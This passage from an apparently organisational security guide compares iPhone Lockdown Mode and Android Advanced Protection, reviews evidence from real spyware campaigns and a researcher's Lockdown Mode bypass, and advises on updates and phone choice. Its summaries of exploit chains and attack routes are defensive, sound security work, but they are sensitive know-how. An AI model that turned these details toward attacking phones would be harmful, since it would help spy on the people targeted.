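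Advanced Protection includes the Memory Tagging Extension, a processor feature that labels each block of memory and each reference to it. If a program uses a reference whose label doesn't match the block's, the processor can stop the program. An attack through a memory flaw like NICKNAME therefore has a good chance of causing a crash instead of succeeding. Google warns that the feature may slow the phone down.

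The mode also blocks apps from unknown sources, which stops attacks that depend on persuading the target to install a fake app. Android's malware scanner, Play Protect, stays on permanently and, according to Google (2025), scans in real time any app it has never scanned before. Only verified accessibility tools can use Android's accessibility services, which a malicious app could otherwise abuse to read the screen. Like Lockdown Mode on an iPhone, Advanced Protection turns off 2G and restricts wired connections while the screen is locked.

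A phone in Advanced Protection restarts itself after 72 hours locked. The restart makes the data on a lost or seized phone unreadable until somebody unlocks it, and would also remove spyware that can't survive a restart. But a phone in daily use never stays locked for three days, so its owner still has to restart it by hand to remove such spyware.

Much of the rest of Advanced Protection defends against thieves and scammers. For example, the phone locks itself if it detects a snatching movement or stays offline for a long time, and an automatic assistant can screen calls. Owners can also turn on intrusion logging, which keeps records that help investigators.

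The protections available in Advanced Protection depend on the phone. The mode requires Android 16 or later, according to Android Authority. Google limits the 2G block to "supported devices" and memory tagging to "supported apps". Memory tagging also needs a processor that supports it, which many Android phones lack. Call screening works only in Google's Phone app and only in some regions. Warnings about suspicious links come from Google Messages, and the browser protections apply to Chrome, so someone who uses a different messaging app or browser may get less protection than they expect. Google doesn't list the supported models, so a company buying phones for its staff should first ask the manufacturer about memory tagging and the 2G block.

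### How the two compare

| | Lockdown Mode | Advanced Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | iPhone, iPad and Mac; a paired Apple Watch follows the iPhone | Phones and tablets with Android 16 or later |
| Files in messages | Messages blocks most types | No block listed |
| Links in messages | Plain text, with no preview | Google Messages warns about links from unknown senders |
| Web pages | JIT compilation and some other features off | JavaScript optimizer and WebGPU off in Chrome; HTTPS where possible |
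| Calls from strangers | FaceTime calls blocked; ordinary calls ring | Screening in Google's Phone app, in some regions |
| Memory errors | No extra protection listed | Memory tagging in supported apps |
| New software | No new configuration profiles | No apps from unknown sources |
| Mobile network | 2G off | 2G off on supported phones |
| Wi-Fi | Doesn't join nonsecure networks automatically | No setting listed |
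| Wired connections | Owner must unlock the phone first | Restricted while the screen is locked |
| Exceptions | Chosen websites and apps; 2G | No changes to individual settings |

The two modes differ most in the first two rows, which cover messages. An Android phone in Advanced Protection still accepts the file types that Lockdown Mode blocks, and relies on making flaws in their decoders harder to exploit. On paper, Lockdown Mode removes more of the zero-click attack surface, while Advanced Protection is easier to use day to day.

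### Turning the modes on

Apple advises owners to install the latest software before turning on Lockdown Mode. iDrop News recommends setting up a VPN first too, because a VPN, which routes a phone's internet traffic through another network, may depend on a configuration profile.

| Device | Steps |
|---|---|
| iPhone or iPad | Settings > Privacy & Security > Lockdown Mode > Turn On Lockdown Mode > Turn On & Restart, then enter the passcode |
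| Mac | Apple menu > System Settings > Privacy & Security > Lockdown Mode > Turn On, enter the password if asked, then Turn On & Restart |
| Apple Watch | Nothing to do: with watchOS 10 or later, it follows the paired iPhone |
| Android phone | Settings > Security & Privacy > Advanced Protection > Device protection; choose whether to use intrusion logging, then Turn on, and restart if prompted |
| Google account | On the same Advanced Protection page, tap Account protection and follow the instructions |

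An Android phone needs a screen lock before its owner can turn on Advanced Protection. Apple users have to turn on Lockdown Mode separately on each iPhone, iPad and Mac, but the first device prompts them to turn it on for the others on the same Apple Account. Following the prompts is worthwhile because a linked Mac often holds copies of the same messages. After the FBI seized *Washington Post* reporter Hannah Natanson's phone in January 2026, agents got her Signal messages from a linked work laptop that her fingerprint unlocked, according to this week in security's *Apple's Lockdown Mode*.

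With Android's Advanced Protection on, apps from unknown sources stay on the phone but no longer receive updates. Old versions may have known flaws, so the owner should delete these apps or replace them with versions from Google's store.

### What an exception lets back in

Apple lets owners exclude an app, or a website in Safari, from Lockdown Mode's web restrictions. It recommends doing this only for trusted apps and sites, and only if necessary.

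Excluding a site restores JIT compilation and the other blocked features for any code on its pages. If an attacker has planted an exploit there, the browser has only an ordinary iPhone's protections against it. Attackers have put iPhone exploits on the Mongolian government's websites and on ordinary Ukrainian ones, so trusting a site's owner isn't enough. A small site that the employee needs for one form is a better candidate for an exception than a news site they read every day, and they should remove the exception afterward.

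Excluding an app from Lockdown Mode lifts the restrictions on the web content the app displays. A bank's app probably displays only the bank's own pages. But a chat or social media app may open any link a stranger sends, so excluding it would undo much of the mode's protection.

Apple's Lockdown Mode has no exception for attachments. An employee who needs a blocked file has to turn off the whole mode or get the file another way. It is usually easiest to ask the sender to email it, then open it on a work computer. 2G has its own switch in the settings, so someone with poor coverage can turn it back on and keep the other protections.

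Android is stricter about individual settings. Owners can't adjust them until they turn Advanced Protection off, according to Android Authority's *Android 16 introduces Advanced Protection mode to fortify your phone against threats* (2025). That could be a problem at an AI developer whose staff try out unreleased Android apps on their own phones. Giving them a separate test phone would be better than letting them leave the mode off.

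### Three months in Lockdown Mode

Mader and colleagues carried out the first academic study of Lockdown Mode in everyday use. They thought it too risky to recruit likely targets, so the first author, a computer scientist, used the mode and kept a journal, a method known as autoethnography. The study began in June 2023 with a month on the author's usual Android phone to practice keeping the journal. The author then used an iPhone XR for a month with ordinary settings, followed by three months with Lockdown Mode kept on. Every evening, the author answered the same scripted questions about the day's phone use and any problems. The other authors discussed the entries at weekly meetings.

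The journal had 415 entries, 203 of them from the Lockdown Mode period. For most of that time, the author noticed few big changes, and wrote early on that the mode "could as well not be active". But it caused problems in particular situations. On a hike, the website with the route no longer showed its map, and the author had to rely on a friend to navigate. Messages blocked PDF and Word files and hid their names, so the author couldn't tell what they were. Copying a link from the middle of a paragraph was awkward.

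Notifications annoyed the author most. The phone repeatedly showed a notice that it was not sharing screen-time data with the family group, and the author found no way to turn the notice off. Another appeared whenever the phone blocked a caller's or sender's contact card. None of these notices concerned an attack, and a person who sees dozens of harmless warnings may well ignore a real one. The phone also kept sending the author's own contact details to other people by default, so someone using an alias with some contacts could reveal their real name without noticing.

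The author also tended to blame Lockdown Mode for unrelated faults. After failing to buy a transit ticket, the author learned that the app was at fault only by trying again and talking to people who had the same problem. The study criticizes Apple for explaining too little about what the mode changes and which attacks it is meant to stop.

A study of one person can show what may go wrong but not how often it happens to others. The person studied, one of the authors, was technically skilled and faced no real threat, and the authors acknowledge that rare frustrations are easier to remember than uneventful days. Still, the impression that the mode is mostly unobtrusive matches that of a journalist who has used it since its launch and wrote in *this week in security* that it doesn't get in the way after a short learning curve. Both know a lot about security, so a recruiter or an executive's partner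 may find the mode harder to use and would benefit from having somebody to call.

The study covers iOS 16 and 17, and Apple has since fixed one of the main annoyances. Lockdown Mode used to block most web fonts because a malicious font file can exploit the code that draws it, and many sites lost their icons or looked broken. Dubost (2023), a contributor to WebKit, wrote in *[Lockdown Mode] Add logging to the console and the build* that 90% of the issues reported so far concerned fonts. Since version 26, Safari has checked each font with a new Safe Font Parser and loaded those that pass. WebKit expects almost all pages to display their own fonts with this change. Phones on older software still depend on a list of trusted fonts, as Roriz (2025) explained in *[Lockdown] Update list of trusted fonts for Facebook.com (down levels)*.

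FaceTime may have become slightly less convenient. The version of Apple's list that the study reproduces allowed calls from anyone the owner had ever called, but the current list adds a 30-day limit. It still includes the restrictions on links and attachments.

### Why people switch it off

The blocked attachments are probably the most serious problem, because the only way to open one in Messages is to turn off all of Lockdown Mode's protections at once. Mader's team doubted that people who had to do this regularly would keep turning the mode back on. Employees who exchange a lot of documents through Messages should therefore start sending them another way before they turn on Lockdown Mode.

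Some people turn off Lockdown Mode because they lose their mobile signal. In the Apple forum thread *iOS 26 Cellular doesn't work after update* (2025), one user suggested turning it off to fix the problem, and King Tony Fresh (2025) started another thread called *Lockdown Mode disables cellular network on iPhone*. These anecdotes don't establish the cause. Since Lockdown Mode turns off 2G, it makes sense to see whether turning 2G back on restores the signal before turning off the whole mode.

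Users can easily forget that Lockdown Mode is off. Safari displays a banner while it is on, but the rest of the phone gives little sign either way, and the study's author was sometimes unsure. The settings page shows the current state reliably on a clean phone, but Jamf demonstrated that malware already on an iPhone can make Lockdown Mode look active when it provides no protection. Turning the mode on therefore does not fix a phone that may already have spyware on it.

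A security team can't directly see whether Lockdown Mode is on for an employee's personal iPhone, so it has to ask the employee. Android apps can check whether Advanced Protection is on, according to Android Authority. A company's own app could therefore remind an employee to turn it back on. Android 16 also shows the phone's owner which apps have checked.

### Whether a website can tell

Websites have been able to detect Lockdown Mode since it appeared. In 2022, John Ozbay, the head of the privacy company Cryptee, built a page that recognized the mode from missing features such as custom fonts. He told Vice that any website or online ad could do the same. EFF added a similar test to Cover Your Tracks, its tool that shows people how identifiable their browser is. It warned that users of the mode would stand out because so few people turn it on.

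The font test is much less useful now that Safari loads nearly all fonts. But a page can still check whether WebAssembly or another blocked feature is available, or time a calculation that would run much faster with JIT compilation. Safari 26 hides some of the phone's characteristics from known tracking scripts, but this is unlikely to stop an attacker who writes a new one. A page can probably find similar clues in Chrome on Android when its optimizer and WebGPU are off, although WebGPU could also be missing because the phone is older.

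Being recognizable in this way adds little risk for an AI developer's staff. An operator who sends an employee a link already knows whom they are targeting, and learning that the phone is in Lockdown Mode doesn't give them a way around it. The risk is greater for somebody traveling in a country that monitors visitors' browsing, where an unusual phone setting could draw attention to someone nobody was watching before.

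## Evidence on whether hardened modes stop spyware

A list of the features a hardened mode disables shows which routes it closes to attackers, but not how often real attacks on protected phones fail. The best evidence on that comes from a Pegasus attack in October 2022, weeks after Apple released Lockdown Mode.

### The Pegasus attack of October 2022

Citizen Lab's *Triple Threat* (2023) describes three zero-click exploit chains that NSO's customers used in 2022. Citizen Lab found two of them only on phones running iOS 15, which had no Lockdown Mode. The third, PWNYOURHOME, also worked against iOS 16. The attack started with data sent to HomeKit and succeeded even if the phone's owner had never set up a smart home with it. The phone then downloaded PNG images through iMessage, and the process that handled them crashed. On one phone, the attacker's email address appeared in HomeKit about eight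 minutes before Pegasus was running.

For a short time, people using Lockdown Mode saw a notification when someone tried to attack their phones with PWNYOURHOME. Citizen Lab worked from victims' screenshots of these notifications and found no phone in Lockdown Mode on which the attack had succeeded. According to BNN Bloomberg (2023), Apple said the mode had "disrupted this sophisticated attack" before the company or outside researchers knew of the threat. A software update can't protect against a zero-day in this way.

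Lockdown Mode probably stopped the attack at the HomeKit step. It blocks invitations to Apple services from strangers but still lets Messages receive images, which the second step used. An attacker who replaced the HomeKit step might therefore have been able to keep the rest of the chain.

The evidence also covers a very short period. Citizen Lab saw no infections on iOS 16.1 or later, and Apple released iOS 16.1 in late October 2022. After that, PWNYOURHOME seems to have failed on any up-to-date iPhone, so the lack of infections on phones in Lockdown Mode is weak evidence that the mode added protection.

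The notifications soon stopped, although Citizen Lab had no sign that NSO had stopped using the exploit chain. It suspected that NSO had learned to detect Lockdown Mode and avoid triggering the warning. NSO was also deleting more from the phones' logs than before, which made both failed and successful attacks harder to find. An employee in Lockdown Mode could therefore be targeted without seeing a warning.

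### Predator, Coruna and a seized phone

MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026) reports that Citizen Lab has also confirmed that Lockdown Mode blocked a Predator attack. The article doesn't give the date, identify the exploit or describe what the researchers saw, so the evidence is weaker than for the Pegasus case. The Predator case is still useful because that spyware comes from a different vendor.

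A judgment that Lockdown Mode would have blocked an attack on a phone where it was turned off is easier to make than an observation of a real block, but it is weaker evidence. Lange compared three iMessage attacks. One began with a digital pass and another with a watch face design, and Lockdown Mode would probably have rejected both files. Whether it would have blocked the PDF in the third, FORCEDENTRY, is less certain, because the PDF was disguised as an animated image and the mode lets some images through. The attackers also built all three for ordinary iPhones, and they might have built something else if their targets had been using Lockdown Mode.

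Google found that Coruna, the iPhone hacking kit that may have come from a US contractor, checks for Lockdown Mode and stops if the mode is on. MacRumors (2026) took this as a sign that the mode works. The attackers apparently wanted to avoid leaving traces that could expose them, such as a crash log that leads Apple to the flaw they use. People who use Lockdown Mode are also more likely than most to have an expert examine their phones.

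Lockdown Mode may therefore protect its users even from an exploit that would have worked on their phones. How much this helps depends on the attacker's aim, because an operator who attacks many people can skip a few protected phones, but one who is after a particular researcher at an AI developer has a reason to wait for an exploit chain that works against the mode.

The FBI had the iPhone of *Washington Post* reporter Hannah Natanson, but its forensic team could not extract the data because the phone was in Lockdown Mode, according to a court record quoted in Schneier's *iPhone Lockdown Mode Protects Washington Post Reporter*. The FBI may have had other techniques to try. The case is relevant to an employee whose phone might be seized at a border, but it isn't evidence about spyware that arrives over the internet.

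### What Apple and Amnesty have said

In March 2026, Apple told TechCrunch that it was not aware of any successful mercenary spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode. According to MacTech (2026), Apple first made this claim a year after the mode came out. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads Amnesty International's security lab, said he and his colleagues had also seen no evidence of such an attack succeeding.

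Apple can learn about attacks using data from its devices, while Amnesty examines the phones of people who may have been attacked. Amnesty also has no commercial reason to praise an Apple feature, so their agreement is more reassuring than Apple's claim alone.

But each was describing only what it had noticed. The MacRumors headline that no iPhone in Lockdown Mode has ever been hacked goes further than Apple did. Both statements also cover only mercenary spyware, not tools that states build for themselves. Operation Triangulation may have involved such tools.

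### The demonstration of November 2026

Apple sent another large round of threat notifications in late October 2026 (TechSpot, *Apple is warning iPhone users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware*, 2026). The notifications do not seem to have brought to light any infection of a phone in Lockdown Mode. Two weeks later, Adorno (*Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode*, 2026) described Calif's unrelated AirDrop attack as the first confirmation that the mode can be beaten.

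On November 3, Calif posted a video of its attack on an iPhone 18 Pro with Lockdown Mode on and a version of iOS older than 27.2. The user accepts a malicious PDF over AirDrop, and soon afterward the screen shows Calif's own animation as proof that the team controls the phone. The user then installs iOS 27.2, and the animation returns when they enter the passcode. MacRumors' *iPhone Jailbreak Gets Past Lockdown Mode and Survives an Update* (2026) called this a jailbreak, which means removing Apple's restrictions to gain deeper access to the phone. It is unclear whether the attack also works on a phone that already runs iOS 27.2.

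Some people doubted the video. The anoni.net community's *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) cites the website MacTrast, which pointed out that AI makes such videos easy to fake and that Calif could have hacked the phone before the recording began. At the time, Calif had published no technical details and Apple had not responded.

Rechsteiner reports that Stefan Esser, a member of the team, has since explained part of the attack to the German news site Heise. In Lockdown Mode, a PDF that arrives through AirDrop or Safari opens in Apple's Preview app. Preview then runs with Memory Integrity Enforcement, a defense against attacks that misuse a program's memory. Preview doesn't use this defense when Lockdown Mode is off. Calif found a way around it. The hack still worked after the update because it relied on a flaw in a part of the phone that the update doesn't change. Apple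 had not fixed that flaw because Calif had not yet sent it the details.

Esser's account makes it less likely that the video was faked, though outsiders still can't check the attack. It also suggests that Lockdown Mode adds memory protection in Preview, which Apple's public list of the mode's features doesn't include.

Apple's March statement is still true, because Calif's members are researchers and the phone was their own. But Esser dismissed such statements as mostly marketing. In his view, Lockdown Mode can't prevent attacks outright, but it can switch off features, tighten protections and turn some zero-click attacks into one-click attacks. He added that an earlier Calif jailbreak, shown at a Paris conference in October, had also worked in Lockdown Mode.

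A careful person is much safer when an attack needs one click instead of none. By default, an iPhone accepts AirDrop files only from contacts, and if the owner opens it to everyone, the setting reverts after ten minutes. An attacker using AirDrop would have to be nearby and get the target to accept the file. But Esser also mentions PDFs that arrive through Safari. If the same exploit works on those, the attacker could be anywhere and would only need the target to open a link. Employees in the top tier should therefore open unexpected PDFs on a work computer, even if their phones are in Lockdown Mode.

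Calif also uses AI to look for flaws. According to Rechsteiner, the team said in a talk that it had access to an unreleased OpenAI model that can help build zero-click and one-click attacks within hours. Most of Lockdown Mode's good record dates from when finding a new exploit chain took far more skilled labor. If many attackers get such help, it may become practical for them to build chains specifically for the few people who use the mode.

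### How much a clean record can prove

The lack of known infections would be strong evidence that hardened modes work if thousands of attacks on protected phones had failed, but very weak evidence if there had been only five attacks. Nobody has published the number of attacks.

Suppose attackers have made 30 attempts on phones in Lockdown Mode, with no known successes. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 30 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound on the success rate. A rate much above 10% would therefore be hard to reconcile with the record.

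However, infections often go unnoticed, as they did for years at Kaspersky. If investigators detect only half of all successful attempts, each attempt has a probability of *p*/2 of becoming a *known* success, and the upper bound on *p* doubles to about 19%.

The table gives the upper bound for other combinations, all of them equally hypothetical.

| Attempts, with no known success | Every success detected | Half detected | One in ten detected |
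|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% | No limit |
| 30 | 10% | 19% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% |

These are the highest success rates that fit the assumed record, and the true rate could be far lower. But the calculation treats each attempt as a separate test, which overstates the strength of the record. If Lockdown Mode blocks one step of a chain, the chain will fail on every phone in that mode, so 30 attempts with the same chain amount to little more than one test. It may make more sense to count chains instead of attempts. With two chains tested, one for Pegasus and one for Predator, and no successes, the upper bound on the chance that the next chain gets through is 78%. Similarly, once a vendor has a chain that works in Lockdown Mode, that chain will probably work against most people who use the mode.

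A low success rate for attacks on phones in Lockdown Mode wouldn't show how much the mode helped. Attacks on ordinary iPhones also fail, and there is no public figure for how often. People who turn on Lockdown Mode probably install updates sooner and open fewer strange links than other targets, so they would be harder to infect even without it. But they may also face better-equipped attackers, and experts may be more likely to examine their phones, so infections would be less likely to be missed. It is hard to say which of these differences matters most.

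An operator who can't get into a researcher's iPhone may try a partner's phone or the researcher's laptop instead, and a successful attack on either wouldn't count as a failure of Lockdown Mode.

Lockdown Mode is still worth turning on for people in the top and middle tiers, since it has interrupted at least one real attack and causes most users little inconvenience. But the record doesn't justify treating a phone in Lockdown Mode as safe. If an employee receives a threat notification, the security team should respond with the same urgency whether or not the phone was in Lockdown Mode.

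### Attacks that Lockdown Mode leaves possible

Lockdown Mode can't help much if the flaw is in software it leaves on. A possible example is a flaw in CoreGraphics, the Apple software that draws PDFs, which Apple fixed on September 28, 2026. Apple said attackers may have used the flaw against specific people on versions of iOS before 27.

*Apple CoreGraphics PoC Emerges* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Calif studied the fix and built a PDF that triggers the flaw. The PDF contains a font with extremely large coordinates, which cause the phone to set aside too little memory for a character and then write data beyond it. This can happen while an app makes a preview of an attachment. Calif's file crashes the program, but the team didn't turn the crash into a working attack.

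The attackers may have delivered their PDF through WhatsApp. Security staff at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, discovered the flaw, and a new version of the app checks PDFs for suspicious fonts before processing them automatically. Calif regards these checks as circumstantial evidence and removed an earlier statement that WhatsApp could deliver such a file. If WhatsApp was the route, Lockdown Mode's block on attachments in Messages would not have applied. It is unclear whether any other part of the mode would have stopped the attack.

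Lockdown Mode also does nothing about spyware that is already on the phone. Jamf made this point in December 2023 with a fake version of the mode (Paganini, 2023, *Experts demonstrate a post-exploitation tampering technique to display Fake Lockdown mode*). The owner of an infected phone could switch on Lockdown Mode, watch the phone appear to restart and then see the usual notices in Safari. The trick doesn't rely on a flaw in Lockdown Mode or iOS, according to AppleInsider's *Jamf shares exploit that fools users*.

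Turning on Lockdown Mode normally restarts the phone, which may clear out spyware that can't survive a restart. If the restart is fake, the spyware keeps running, while the owner believes that the phone has restarted and that Lockdown Mode is on.

Apple made the trick harder in iOS 17 by moving Lockdown Mode into the kernel, the most heavily protected part of the operating system. According to Dark Reading's *Apple 'Lockdown Mode' Attack Subverts Key iPhone Security Feature*, malware generally can't undo the mode's changes there without a real restart, which might also remove the malware. The best time to turn on Lockdown Mode is still when the phone is new. Someone who has just received a suspicious message should also turn it on, but doing so won't show whether the phone is already infected.

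### Little evidence for Android

There is little public evidence on whether Android's Advanced Protection stops mercenary spyware. Researchers saw Lockdown Mode interrupt a real Pegasus attack, but there is no well-known equivalent for Advanced Protection. A lack of reported failures is also weak evidence that it works, because researchers have had three years less to observe it than Lockdown Mode.

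The argument for Advanced Protection therefore depends on its design. The mode turns off Chrome's JavaScript optimizer, a frequent target of past exploits, which should make some attacks fail, but attackers can look for flaws elsewhere in the browser. In November 2026, the security company Sekoia described a campaign that used hacked websites to attack Android phones running older versions of Chrome, according to *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android*. The attackers combined a Chrome flaw with one in a graphics chip's driver, and fixes for both were already available. Testing those exploits on phones without the fixes, with Advanced Protection on and off, would show whether the mode stops them.

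Android also relies heavily on memory tagging, which is related to the iPhone protection that Calif bypassed. Calif's success shows that skilled attackers can get past this type of defense, though the same method might not work on Android.

Android users at an AI developer should still turn on Advanced Protection, since it is free and causes little inconvenience. But for someone in the top tier who is choosing a new phone and has no strong preference, the evidence favors an iPhone in Lockdown Mode.

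## Updating, restarting and removing ways in

A hardened mode makes the flaws in a phone's software harder to reach but doesn't remove them, as updates do. Prompt updating has stronger evidence behind it than any other everyday habit that protects a personal phone. The choice of phone is next in importance, because recent hardware blocks many attacks on flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Restarting often and keeping fewer apps help less, but they take almost no effort.

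### Old flaws still work on old software

Updates can't stop an attack that uses a zero-day, as the Graphite infections of 2025 showed. Once a fix is out, the attack works only on phones that haven't installed it. Spyware operators keep attacking those phones for months or even years.

One good example is the Pegasus infection of an iPhone belonging to a member of Serbia's student protest movement. After Apple sent the person a threat notification, Citizen Lab examined the phone with the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, and found strong traces of Pegasus from December 2025 and January 2026. It was a zero-click attack through iMessage, so caution would not have helped. But Citizen Lab believes Apple had fixed the flaw by iOS 18.4.1, released in April 2025. If so, an update more than seven months old would have stopped the attack. Operators also have no reason to risk exposing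 a new exploit when an old one still works.

### Coruna and DarkSword

Two iPhone exploit kits that researchers described in March 2026 show how far old exploits can spread. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows the first kit through three groups of users. In February 2025, a customer of a surveillance vendor was using it in highly targeted attacks. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on many Ukrainian websites, including online shops and sellers of industrial equipment, and delivered it only to selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, Chinese criminals had put it on fake finance and cryptocurrency websites, where it attacked vulnerable iPhones regardless of location. Their version searched for cryptocurrency wallets and for phrases such as "bank account" in the owner's notes. Google doesn't know how the kit passed from one group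 to another, but suspects a market in second-hand exploits.

Coruna included an exploit for a browser flaw that had been a zero-day. Apple fixed the flaw in iOS 17.3 on January 22, 2024, so the fix was a year old when Google first saw the kit and nearly two years old when criminals were using it. Two of the kit's other exploits relied on flaws that attackers first used in Operation Triangulation.

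DarkSword worked on newer software. Researchers found it on the same servers as Coruna, according to Claims Journal's *Researchers Uncover iPhone Spyware Capable of Penetrating Millions of Devices* (2026).

| | Coruna | DarkSword |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | 23 exploits, forming five full chains | One chain using six flaws |
| Vulnerable versions | iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1 | iOS 18.4 to 18.7 |
| First seen | February 2025 | November 2025 |
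| Known users | A surveillance vendor's customer; a suspected Russian espionage group; Chinese criminals | An unidentified group with a fake Snapchat site for Saudi users; customers of the Turkish vendor PARS Defense; the same suspected Russian group |

Three of the six flaws DarkSword exploited were zero-days when attackers used them, yet updates still helped. According to Google's list of fixes, iOS 18.7.2 fixed the two flaws that the chain needed for its last steps. A phone on that version still had all three zero-days, but the chain as Google observed it should have failed there. The first release of iOS 26 contained several of the same flaws, but DarkSword didn't support it. One group's copy still couldn't handle iOS 18.7 properly two months after its release, so attackers evidently need time to catch up with new versions.

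Criminals have since started using DarkSword too. *Spyware DarkSword útočí na staré iOS* (Krejčí, 2026) describes a new variant that steals saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from iPhones without the latest updates. Criminal attacks made up most of the detections of such spyware in a security report covered by AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026). An employee no government has targeted can therefore still lose work passwords to a thief, who might sell them to someone more interested in the employer.

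Apple responded to the two kits by directly warning people with old software. MacRumors' *Apple Now Sending Critical Security Alerts to iPhones* (2026) describes a "Critical Software" notice on the Lock Screen, which told owners that Apple knew of attacks on their version of iOS and urged them to update. Employees could easily mistake this notice for a threat notification, but it doesn't mean that anyone has targeted them.

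Apple's *Update iOS to protect your iPhone from web attacks* states that updated phones were never at risk from these attacks, and that Lockdown Mode blocked them even on old software. On March 11, 2026, Apple released fixes to iOS 15 and 16 for phones that can't run newer versions. On April 1 it offered iOS 18.7.7 to more models, so that phones with automatic updates would install it. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* (2026) says the fixes for DarkSword first shipped in 2025, but Google's list shows that one of them first shipped in iOS 26.3, in February 2026.

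### What a delay costs

Suppose Apple releases ten updates a year that each fix a flaw attackers are already exploiting. Someone who installs each one after 14 days spends 10 × 14 = 140 days of the year exposed to attacks that a fix would have stopped. Installing each one after 2 days cuts this to 20 days. Updating sooner therefore removes 120 days of exposure, though it doesn't shorten the time before each fix comes out.

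Ten is a high figure for flaws that Apple knows attackers have used. Apple disclosed the first of 2026 in February, and attackers had exploited it on versions before iOS 26, according to CyberScoop's *Apple discloses first actively exploited zero-day of 2026* (2026). The CoreGraphics flaw in late September was only the second, according to Fadilpašić's *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks* (2026). With two updates, the same delays add up to 28 days and 4 days.

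Updates also fix many flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. In July 2026, Apple fixed 187 flaws across its products and marked none of them as exploited, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Apple Patches Everything (July 2026)* (2026). Kovacs (2026), in *iOS, macOS 27.2 Patch 286 Bugs*, counted 286 in one pair of releases that October. Most are probably of little use to a spyware vendor, but an attacker can compare the old software with the new to see what changed, then build an exploit for phones that haven't updated. Waiting to update is therefore risky even when Apple reports no attacks.

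The Serbian case and Coruna are strong evidence against falling months behind on updates. Neither shows an attack in the first two weeks after a fix, so they don't settle whether updating within 2 days is much safer than updating within 14. That depends on how fast attackers can turn a fix into a working exploit.

### Whether AI speeds up attackers

Calif, the security team that later got past Lockdown Mode, found two flaws in macOS on April 25, 2026, and had a working exploit by May 1. Anthropic's AI model Mythos Preview helped throughout. Calif reports that the model found the flaws quickly because they belonged to familiar types, but that getting past Apple's newest memory protection took human expertise.

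This is the time from finding a flaw to exploiting it. An attacker who starts from a fix skips much of the search, because the update shows where the flaw was. Calif got as far as a crash this way with the CoreGraphics flaw. Its later remark about an unreleased OpenAI model suggests the rest of the work is also getting faster.

These accounts come from very skilled researchers describing their own work, and they don't establish that spyware vendors now exploit fixes within days. There is less evidence about real attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group noticed that an AI model may have written some comments in the code the criminals added to Coruna, but that code steals data and doesn't break into the phone. Still, a small team with an AI model needed less than a week for a harder task, so it makes little sense to plan for attackers who need months.

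AI also helps defenders. OpenAI's Codex Security received credit for finding nine of the flaws Apple fixed in August 2026, VietNamNet reported, and Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* mentions 38 flaws the team had reported to Apple since March. More fixes make an updated phone safer, but they also give attackers more flaws to study and use against people who are slow to update.

### Making quick updates practical

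Two days is a reasonable target for installing updates in the top and middle tiers. Employees should turn on automatic updates and check by hand after news of an exploited flaw, because an automatic update may not arrive the same day. The security team can watch the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and send staff the exact version number to look for. CISA added the CoreGraphics flaw to this list, as Hamilton (2026) reported in *The Latest iOS 26 Update Blocks A Serious Security Threat*.

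People often put off updates because they dislike new features or fear new bugs. Apple announced in June 2026 that it might publish occasional security-only updates, which should reduce that reluctance. It also issues Background Security Improvements, small patches between full updates. Apple's *Background Security Improvements by date* lists one from March 17, 2026, for the WebKit browser engine. Employees should check that their phones install these patches automatically.

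Installing security updates for an older major version of iOS is a poor substitute for moving to the newest one. Kovacs, in *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'*, reported that Meta had found the CoreGraphics flaw. The fix first came out in late September 2026, but iOS 18 didn't get it until about a month later. Earlier, iOS 18.7.2 came out three days after iOS 26.1 and apparently lacked some of its fixes, according to heise online's *Apple Releases iOS 18.7.2 and iPadOS 18.7.2*. Even iOS 26 can get fixes late. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6.1 and iPadOS 26.6.1* (2026) explains that the update included fixes that had first appeared in test versions of iOS 27, where attackers could have studied them.

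On Android, operating system fixes come through the phone's manufacturer, and some manufacturers are much slower than others. Chrome and other apps update separately through Google's store. An Android user needs to check for both kinds of update, because a campaign like the one Sekoia described can combine flaws in the operating system with flaws in apps.

### Choosing a phone

A phone that no longer gets updates stays vulnerable to every flaw found afterward. Apple usually supports iPhones for a long time. The iPhone 11, released in 2019, still received iOS 26.6.1 in August 2026. Support periods vary more among Android manufacturers. Google promises seven years of updates for recent Pixels, but some cheaper phones get only a few. Before buying an Android phone, an employee should check when support for that model ends, counting the promised years from when the model first went on sale.

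The other reason to buy a recent phone is memory protection. Known mercenary spyware chains exploit memory errors, and two kinds are especially common. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of a block of memory into the next one. In a use-after-free error, such as the NICKNAME flaw, a program keeps using a block after the phone has released it for another purpose.

Apple's defense against both, Memory Integrity Enforcement, arrived with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air in September 2025. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, the defense builds on memory tagging, a labeling method also used in Android's Advanced Protection. Neighboring blocks of memory have different tags, so an overflow from one block into the next fails. When the phone reuses a block, it changes the tag, so a program using the old tag can't access the block.

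The tags are only four bits long, which allows 16 values, so a blind guess has roughly a one in 16 chance of being right. A wrong guess usually crashes the program and may leave a log for investigators. Attackers would therefore much rather discover a tag than guess it, and Apple added several defenses to keep tags secret. The phone's software also sorts memory by the type of data it holds, which makes it harder for attackers to put harmful data where they can use it. Older iPhones also sort memory this way but don't have the tags.

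Apple's attack team spent five years trying to defeat the system. It tried to rebuild exploit chains that attackers had used before and couldn't restore any of them, even by substituting new flaws. Apple's published chart covers six of these chains. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the company that sells the phones, and attackers can design new chains around the protection. Apple acknowledges that a few errors get through, such as an overflow that stays inside a single block of memory.

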